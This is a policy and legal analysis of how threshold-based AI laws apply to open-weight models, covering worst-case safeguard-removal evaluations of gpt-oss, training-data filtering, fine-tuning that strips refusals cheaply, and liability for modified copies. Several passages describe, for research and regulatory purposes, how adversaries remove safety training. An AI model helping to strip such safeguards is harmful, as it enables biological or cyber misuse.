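Developers cannot act on other people's copies of ordinary releases today, but that might change. Gomes proposes governing open models through the chips that run them, which could verify a model, log training runs or limit computing for unapproved work. If most chips did this, somebody could stop a copy after release. That might be a government or a chip company rather than the developer, in which case a duty on the developer would still be misplaced. Gomes acknowledges that older chips, the difficulty of verifying hardware at scale and the threat to civil liberties are obstacles.

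The last step is the weakest, because a legislature can say what should happen at release instead of leaving a court to choose between two extremes. The EU's Code of Practice already does this for security duties, which end when signatories publish the weights.

If a statute doesn't address whether releasing the weights excuses a developer from duties it can no longer perform, courts could rule either way. In contract law, people are generally not excused from an obligation that they chose to make impossible to perform. A court that applied the same principle here would hold that the developer should have kept the weights private. Another court might refuse to read the statute as a ban on releasing weights, because the legislature didn't write one.

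If a duty ends at release, a developer can escape it by publishing the weights. A company that spends $5 million a year on monitoring a hosted model could save that money by releasing the weights, and the monitoring would stop just as the model became easier to misuse. If the duty instead forbids release, a legislature may have banned open models above the threshold without debating whether it should.

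### Duties to know and to warn

Legislators can avoid the dilemma for many duties by requiring the developer to find out about risks and warn people, rather than to control their copies of the model. Özcan and colleagues find this approach in the Code of Practice, which they say recognises how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks.

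Warnings work best against accidents. A company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and would probably run extra tests if the developer told it to. Such warnings are usually compared to a carmaker's letters to owners about faulty brakes, but a carmaker can find most owners through registration records, whereas many people download a model anonymously or get it from someone other than the developer. A platform that required an account to download large models could pass warnings on to at least some of these users.

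A public warning won't stop someone who wants a model's dangerous capability, and it might tell them which model to download. For biological risks, the developer should therefore send the details to a regulator and to the businesses that can act on them, and tell the public much less.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that threshold duties must either lapse or prohibit release, but it provides no substitute for account bans and shutdowns. If a model would be too dangerous without those controls, only the duties the developer performs before publishing it can help.

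### OpenAI's worst-case evaluation of gpt-oss

A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it further. OpenAI ran the best-documented one before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests before release.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this role, they made one version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, and others trained to be as capable as possible at biology or cyberattacks. They never released these versions.

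They then compared the biology version with three leading Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

- On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others.
- On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.
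- It remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The cyber version improved little, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints.

Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have been misleading. On a set of long-form biology questions, it scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts, though that baseline was only 20%.

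OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public.

The evaluation was demanding, but it gives only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. The testers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and most of their tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They also compared their modified model with the unmodified Chinese models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was, which is safer than the opposite error. The larger weakness is that OpenAI chose the adversary, ran most of the tests and judged the results, even though it wanted to release the model.

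A law could require this kind of evaluation, and an open-weight developer could perform it in full. The statute would have to specify how strong an adversary to assume, since a model might pass against an adversary with $10,000 and fail against one with $1 million. Zhang proposes that developers describe the adversary before they start testing, using six attributes that include money, technical skill and the time available. A start-up may be unable to spend $1 million attacking its own model, so a public testing body might have to do it.

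Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a model only by how much it adds to existing ones. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks serious danger and the best open model scores 50. Four developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the fourth model scores 62. A law based only on added risk would allow all four releases.

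### Can safeguards travel with the weights?

Researchers have repeatedly found that further training can undo the safeguards in open weights. Casper and colleagues think this is true of any model given enough effort, so developers can at best make the safeguards harder to remove. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/440 of the EU's threshold. The researchers trained one model on the full data and the others after removing documents that seemed to contain biological knowledge with potential for misuse.

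The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final phase and removed about half of them, or 5% of the documents in that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

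The filtered models did much worse on questions about the excluded subject, and no better than chance in one format. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge.

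These are good results for a safeguard that needs no further action from the developer. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an adversary able to start such training would probably have the resources to continue. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless research dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create.

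Filtering also limits only what a model learns in training. When the researchers gave a filtered model a document containing the answer, the model could still use it. Another type of safeguard helped with this weakness, but no combination withstood every attack. The models were small, handled only text and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show how a filtered frontier model would perform on real laboratory problems.

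OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biological sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. A likely explanation is that a model can learn most of a subject from half of the texts about it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it, and that developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to compare methods.

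The Arc Institute applied the same idea to a biological design tool. According to its announcement of Evo 2, it left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data but kept those that infect bacteria. Since the model learns only from DNA sequences, this should make it much less useful for designing the excluded viruses. But the protection depends on how hard the missing data is to obtain, and public databases contain many viral sequences. *Deep Ignorance* tested language models, so its figures don't show how long the protection would last in Evo 2.

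Research since then has shown more clearly how little researchers agree on how to measure such protection. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of modification, and describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation because each study chooses its own attacks and measures. One consequence, according to Casper and colleagues, is that inventors of protective methods often report that their methods survive further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test them, the best last for only several hundred training steps. Tse and colleagues mention a newer method that trains selected abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer can then withhold at release. Researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

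A law could require developers to filter their training data, a duty they would complete before release. It could not yet sensibly require that a model resist modification to a fixed degree, because a developer could choose a test that its model would pass.

### A lower threshold for open weights

If safeguards don't reliably survive release, the same test score can indicate more risk for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Tse and colleagues therefore propose that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold "at a *lower* level of (as-released) capability". As-released capability is what the model does with its original safeguards in place.

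Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 on how much biological help they give and sets the threshold at 60. One model could score 70, but its refusals keep it to 40 in ordinary use, so it stays below the threshold as a hosted service. If the developer publishes the weights, the released version will still score 40 in tests, but a skilled adversary could get it to 70. An open-weight model that scores 40 as released may therefore need the same treatment as a hosted model that scores 60.

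Tse and colleagues give two reasons for the difference beyond the removal of safeguards. Public weights reach more people who might misuse them, and they run where nobody is watching. Professional teams can also modify a model and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

A law could achieve the same thing by changing the test instead of the threshold. In a worst-case evaluation, the example model would score 70 and cross the existing threshold of 60. Using the worst-case score and also lowering the threshold to 40 would count the removal of safeguards twice. Some extra margin would still be reasonable, because the evaluation can miss what a better adversary would find, and the developer can't correct that mistake after release. Tse and colleagues ask for both worst-case testing and more cautious thresholds, but they don't say how large the margin should be. A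 fixed margin applied to as-released scores would probably be too large for small models or too small for large ones, since they cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without safeguards grows with its size.

The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can fully open a green model, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model's zone also depends on how well society can defend itself, for example by screening DNA orders, so the same model could become acceptable as defences improve. That makes sense for a hosted service in one country, but an open-weight model is available everywhere, including where DNA sellers check nothing, so the weakest defences may matter more than the average.

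Elsewhere in the framework, however, Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones, because such models add little to what people can already use. But the best closed models have filters and account bans, so a clearly weaker open model could still be the most dangerous one that anybody can use without supervision.

The framework is voluntary, and each developer would apply it to its own models. Z.ai's role in writing it still matters, because a stricter standard for open weights would burden Z.ai more than it would companies that sell only hosted access.

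Enacting the proposal would also change when duties begin. A hosted model could stay below its threshold for a year and then, without any new training, cross the lower one for open weights because its developer decided to publish. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since publishing the weights can require a new report, but the developer can release the report at the same time as the weights. For a lower threshold to have any effect, the decision to publish would have to trigger a new assessment that the developer must finish before anyone can download the model.

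## Who is responsible for a copied or modified model?

The original developer remains responsible for a model it has published, and people who copy or modify the model rarely take on threshold duties. A cheap modification can therefore make a model more dangerous without giving anyone a new duty to test the result. Licences, hosting sites and civil courts offer some control over modified copies, mainly when the responsible party is a business that others can find and sue.

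### One model in four hands

Suppose a company trains an open-weight language model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A small firm downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model to answer questions about laboratory work, which also weakens its refusals. The firm uploads its version to a model-sharing website, and a user downloads it and runs it at home.

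In the EU, the original developer must keep assessing risks and reporting incidents after release, because it trained the model with three times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. It has no duties under California's or New York's law, because both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the AI Act itself does not settle who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, or how much change creates a new one. The Commission's guidelines are meant to fill this gap, and under them the firm would almost certainly not count as the provider of the modified model. If it builds the model into a product, it may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the product is for.

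The answer could differ if the firm had fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers. The European Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service might therefore remain responsible for the resulting models. A firm that downloads the weights controls them and is clearly the modifier.

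The website does not become a provider by hosting the files. The home user has no duties under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. Criminal law still applies to anything the user does with the model. The Act might not apply even if the user made another, large modification and shared the result as a hobby, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

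### The one-third rule

The Commission considers a downstream modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, it uses a compute threshold: the modification must take more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, the line is

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

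Because the number of parameters stays the same, the firm would have to train the model on roughly 17 trillion tokens, about a third as many as the developer used. The table compares this with smaller modifications. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's figure of about $7 million for 10^25 operations.

| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the line | Approximate hardware cost |
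|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens, a typical small fine-tune | 6 × 10^19 | 170,000 times below | $40 |
| 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 1,700 times below | $4,000 |
| 17 trillion tokens | 10^25 | At the line | $7 million |

The Commission chose a relative compute threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would cover people who made minor changes to large models and miss people who thoroughly retrained small ones.

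If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the line is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. So a developer that keeps its compute secret can lower the line for everyone who modifies its model. In the example, though, even the lower figure is about 55,000 times the compute of the small fine-tune.

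A firm that crossed the line would mostly have to document its own changes and data. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm would also take on the heavier duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule does not apply to the original provider's own further training.

### Cheap changes below the line

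The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Gomes thinks the criterion misses the modifications that pose the greatest safety risks, because they need hardly any compute. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The firm in the example could spend a thousand times as much and still be far below the threshold.

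Several modifiers can also change a model substantially together without any one of them crossing the one-third threshold. If three firms modify it in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they add 90% in total.

The underlying test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model, for example by changing its systemic risk. The compute threshold is only an indication, so the European Commission could in principle treat a $40 fine-tune as significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that relied on that answer would have good reason to object if the Commission later held it responsible for a much smaller change.

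The original developer is supposed to deal in advance with many of the modifications that require little compute. The Commission argues that responsibility should move to the modifier above the threshold because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a fair assumption about the removal of refusals, which happens to most popular open models and which a developer can test for before release.

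Holding the original developer responsible is much less fair when someone adds knowledge the developer never had. A laboratory with a small, unpublished set of sensitive biological data could fine-tune the model on it for a few hundred dollars. The developer could not have tested for the effects of data it had never seen, and the laboratory would be far below the compute threshold. A rule based on what a modifier adds or removes would cover this case better than one based on compute.

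Such a rule would need to be narrow, because most people who fine-tune models, for example to write in a company's style or read medical records in Portuguese, could not afford a risk assessment. The high threshold protects them, which is why the Commission presents it as a measure to support innovation. A duty limited to people who publish models after training them on listed biological data would exempt nearly all of them, but it would still miss someone who uploaded a model anonymously.

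### What SB 1047 would have done

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified copies in more detail than the state's current law does. The version both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as the original developer.

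For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the two approaches set similar thresholds, 4 × 10^25 in the EU and 3 × 10^25 in California. They diverge for larger models. If the original used 6 × 10^26, a modifier would need 2 × 10^26 to become a provider in the EU, but California's threshold would still be 3 × 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than either threshold.

SB 1047 instead made the original developer consider what other people might do with its model. The bill called copies and modified versions "covered model derivatives". Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards to keep the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its testing procedure had to address later modifications. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk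 that the model or a derivative would cause such a harm.

Developers had narrower duties after release. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this covered only the training of a covered model and the copies and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours had the same limit for derivatives. Neither duty would have covered the copy on the home user's computer. SB 1047 therefore did not require open-weight developers to do the impossible, although critics often worried that it would.

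The bill did not define "control", which could have caused disputes about copies that a cloud company ran under a contract with the developer. The definition of a derivative also contained what looks like a serious drafting mistake. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the clause would therefore have applied only to fine-tuning that used between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, which excluded the $40 fine-tune.

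Other clauses might still have covered cheap changes. The bill also counted a copy as a derivative if it was combined with other software, as almost every model in use is, or if it was changed by means other than fine-tuning, such as editing the weights directly. A court could also have concluded that the legislature meant to include cheap fine-tuning, since so much of the bill concerned modifications. But a law that depends on covering cheap changes should include them explicitly.

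### How SB 53 counts later training

SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has no category for derivatives. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, count a developer's own later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by stopping at 9 × 10^25 and doing the rest under another name.

The law works less well when different companies carry out the two stages of training. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it appears to be a frontier model. But on the most natural reading of the definition, neither company has used 10^26 itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody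 owes the duties.

The second company could also start from a model that is already above the threshold, such as one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would then be fine-tuning a frontier model, but it would become a frontier developer only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. The original developer must still report critical safety incidents, and the definition of an incident is not limited to copies it controls. However, it would be hard to fault the developer for not reporting misuse of a version it did not know about.

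### Licence terms

A licence could in theory bind everyone who receives a model, because its terms can follow the weights from one person to the next. Few of the most popular models have terms that restrict harmful use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

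| Terms | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| State a licence | 85.0% |
| Use a permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| Have an acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists things that users may not do with a model, such as developing weapons. The count includes only policies that users can find from a model's page or licence. It leaves out the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, because neither their pages nor their licences mention it.

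Usually only the licensor, normally the original developer, could enforce these terms, because regulators and victims are not parties to the licence. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but would have to show that the user had agreed to the policy or at least had proper notice of it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

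The developer could also sue for copyright infringement if it owns a copyright in the weights. That is doubtful, because copyright requires a human author and training sets the weights automatically, but no court has settled the question. If copyright does not protect weights, a licence that relies on copyright gives the developer very little to enforce against somebody who never agreed to it.

Permissive licences may also undermine a developer's restrictions on use. Apache 2.0, which 223 of the 500 models use, grants broad rights to use and modify the work and sets the conditions for redistributing it. Chae and colleagues conclude that these terms leave no room for an additional use policy. A developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and separately prohibits weapons research may therefore have permitted that research through the licence.

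A developer can enforce even a well-drafted licence only if it finds the breach and is willing to pay for a lawsuit. In the example, it might sue the firm, which it can identify and locate, but it will probably never learn what the home user did. Licence terms are most useful against established businesses, which have lawyers who read them, but those businesses were unlikely to build a weapon anyway.

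### Hosting sites and cloud firms

A website that hosts model files offers more practical control than a licence because it can remove the files. It can take down a modified version within minutes, even if it cannot identify the uploader. It can also search for other copies of the same files and refuse to host them.

Removing a model from a hosting site stops new downloads only from that site. If a site removed a model as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b after a week, the site would already have supplied about 700,000 copies, though many would have gone to the same users or to automated systems. Anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere or pass it on directly. Removal therefore works best on a modified version that few people have noticed, and a dangerous model is worth removing quickly.

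Current law gives hosts little reason to look for copied or modified models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must let people report illegal content and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about the content and leaves it up. But a set of weights is not illegal merely because someone could misuse it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects websites from liability for content their users supply. It probably covers uploaded models too, although courts have not decided this.

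Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Hosts could then face lawsuits over the models users upload. They might check uploads more carefully, but with so many to check, they might also remove anything that looked risky, including useful research.

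Cloud firms can control copies that run on their computers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough resources to train a covered model and ask whether they intended to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down resources that such a customer was using to train or run models. The fine for a first violation would have been up to $50,000.

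These duties would have worked for large training runs but missed small modifications. A cluster counted as large if it could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, and with perfect efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days, while the firm's fine-tune of 6 × 10^19 operations takes less than a second. The cloud firm would have had no reason to question a customer about such a small job.

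A home user can compress the example model by storing each weight less precisely, and then run it without a cloud firm. At half a byte per weight instead of two, the model takes up about 50 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive home computer. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own hardware, where cloud firms can't monitor them. Cloud firms have more influence over the largest models, because a model with a trillion parameters would need ten times the memory.

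### Civil liability in the EU

A modifier that owes no duties under the AI Act may still have to compensate people its model harms. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability law, so a firm cannot defend a lawsuit by showing that its modification used less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

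The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a protein design tool on its website would normally be exempt. A company that charges for its software is not exempt, nor is one that takes personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting is less clearly exempt. It charges nothing for the weights but is plainly doing business, so it would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

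A business that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the original author is not. The Directive also treats a business as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. Gomes notes that liability for a modified model can fall on the company that deploys it.

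Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. The firm's $40 fine-tune could meet this test even though its compute is 170,000 times below the Commission's threshold. But if the original developer foresaw that people would weaken the model's refusals, the firm could argue that its modification was not substantial and that the developer remained the manufacturer. A careful risk assessment might then leave the developer with more liability than a careless one.

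The home user and the anonymous uploader would mostly not be liable under the Directive, because they do not supply products commercially. A victim could still sue them for negligence or intentional harm under national law, if anyone could identify them.

### Civil liability in American proposals

In the United States, state courts would decide most claims under ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. The difficult question for open weights is how far a developer is liable for a crime that someone else commits with its model. Several proposals would give courts more guidance.

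The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model bill Ball (2025) drafted privately, makes anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights the developer of the fine-tuned version, with no minimum amount of compute. Under the bill, courts should also consider how a model reached the public and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct how the system ran in the situation that caused the harm. An open-weight developer would usually lack such control over a copy on someone else's computer, which would help its defence but not guarantee its success, because the draft creates no presumption either way.

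Blackburn's draft is tougher on developers. It would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a product as a developer, but the original developer could still be liable. If both contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from either. For example, if a court awarded $100 million and the firm that fine-tuned the model had only $2 million, the original developer could have to pay the other $98 million, even if the firm was mostly to blame. This would protect victims and give large companies a strong reason to test for misuse before publishing weights, but it could also deter them from publishing weights at all.

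The SAFE AI Act's proposed liability for a model's unintended actions clearly suits cases where an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while doing something else. It suits biological misuse less well, because a model that helps a user make a weapon has done what the user intended. The bill would also need to specify whether a fine-tuned copy is still the original developer's model. If it is, the developer could be liable for behaviour a stranger trained into the copy, but if it isn't, a developer might escape liability whenever someone had made a small change.

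Congress may consider other versions. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Lawsuits deter companies best when the companies can afford to pay the likely damages. A start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue could never pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, so the last $900 million or more would not affect its decision to publish a model. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would make an insurer examine the risk before release, but insurers would have very little experience to base prices on.

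## Do the duties reach developers in other countries?

Legally, a developer in Beijing owes much the same duties as one in Paris or San Francisco once its model is available in those markets. But regulators can do little to enforce those duties if the developer has no staff, assets or paying customers in their jurisdiction. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a foreign developer of open-weight models under a threshold law.

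### Why the question is mostly about China

Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and American businesses use them heavily. Two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on this on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, relays one of the report's main figures, that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests to many models, and its customers tend to compare options, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all American AI use. But it leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own servers.

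Price is a large part of the appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies also like being able to modify the weights. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot.

A developer's location doesn't affect who can download its files. But jurisdiction matters only if the model is above a threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below all of them. Its developer, Moonshot, would therefore owe none of the heavier duties for that model even if the company were based in the EU, unless the European Commission designated the model.

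### A start-up with no offices abroad

Suppose a Chinese start-up earns $200 million a year from AI and has no foreign offices. It trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and uploads the weights to an American site that is open to everyone.

| Law | Does it apply? | Must the start-up name a local representative? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including the systemic-risk duties | Yes | €15 million |
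| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably, if the model also meets conditions other than compute | Probably | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but only the lighter duties | No | None, because its revenue is below $500 million |

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established elsewhere, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. The Commission counts a free upload as placing a model on the market. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the start-up needs a representative, but a smaller open-source developer does not.

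The representative acts as the AI Office's contact, answering its questions and keeping the technical documentation for ten years. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the Office why. Fines for breaches of the model duties fall on the provider, not the representative.

The Commission could still evaluate the model without the start-up's help. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for such tests. Its Joint Research Centre already runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, without special access from their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). That project is scientific research, but enforcement staff could use the same method.

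Collecting a fine would be much harder. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's regulatory penalties, so the Commission would depend on assets or income inside the EU. Alibaba sells goods throughout Europe and has a lot to lose there, but the start-up may have no EU assets or income. The Commission reportedly sent requests for information to some Chinese companies in August, but Arab48 notes that the Commission has not named the recipients and that a request does not establish a breach.

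A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. This gives the Commission a company in the EU against which it can enforce the duties, but a small software firm could end up owing systemic-risk duties for a model it did not train and knows little about. The exclusion also doesn't stop Europeans from downloading the model.

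The closest precedents come from privacy law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores and the authority had ordered the company to stop processing the data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 after the privacy regulator intervened, and restored them in April. Both regulators could act because DeepSeek was running a service, but people in both countries could still download the model's weights.

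### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duties begin at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in American state laws. The enforcement decree adds conditions, including how seriously the system could affect people's lives and rights. The operator of a covered system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

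A foreign operator must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any of three tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea

The agent submits the safety results, and the operator is responsible for the agent's violations. The tests based on AI revenue and daily users suit hosted services better than open weights, because a laboratory that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from AI, and nobody can count the daily users of a downloaded file. The start-up in the example would need an agent only because it also sells AI services.

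The fine of 30 million won is too small to deter a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training, and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry does not appear to have used the Act against a foreign developer of open weights.

### American laws and foreign commerce

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where it is based. A California court would also need jurisdiction over the company, which generally depends on whether the company deliberately directed its business at the state. Selling hosted access to Californians would probably be enough. Uploading model weights for anyone in the world to download for free is a much weaker connection, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have tested whether it is sufficient.

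Congress has more power over foreign companies than a state does. The FRONTIER Act's official title, reproduced in PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026), refers to AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", and federal courts have broader jurisdiction over foreign companies than state courts do. Still, a penalty of $10 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets.

The bill's emergency orders might do more, because they also bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. The Secretary of Commerce could argue that an American site does this if it keeps hosting the weights after learning of an order. The site could reply that it acts independently and merely stores the weights. If the Secretary won, the site could have to take down the main download page.

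### What Chinese law requires

China's government can easily enforce rules against these developers, but its published rules barely address releasing weights. The main ones, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from 2023 and cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop the technology without offering such a service. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* confirms that most Chinese rules on AI services bind providers, not users.

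The Interim Measures contain no compute threshold and do not mention publishing weights. On the most natural reading, a developer that only uploads weights does not provide a service. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots in China, and the duties apply to those. But the assessments focus on content, such as political material and discrimination, so passing one shows little about how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

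The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance that a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. It also warns that flaws in an open model spread to the models people build on it. The framework is not binding, and neither is the stricter one that Z.ai helped to write.

China blocks foreign services that break its rules. Article 20 of the Interim Measures directs the internet regulator to arrange technical measures against them. Most democracies would be reluctant to block foreign sites this readily, and blocking works badly against a file that one person can download and pass on.

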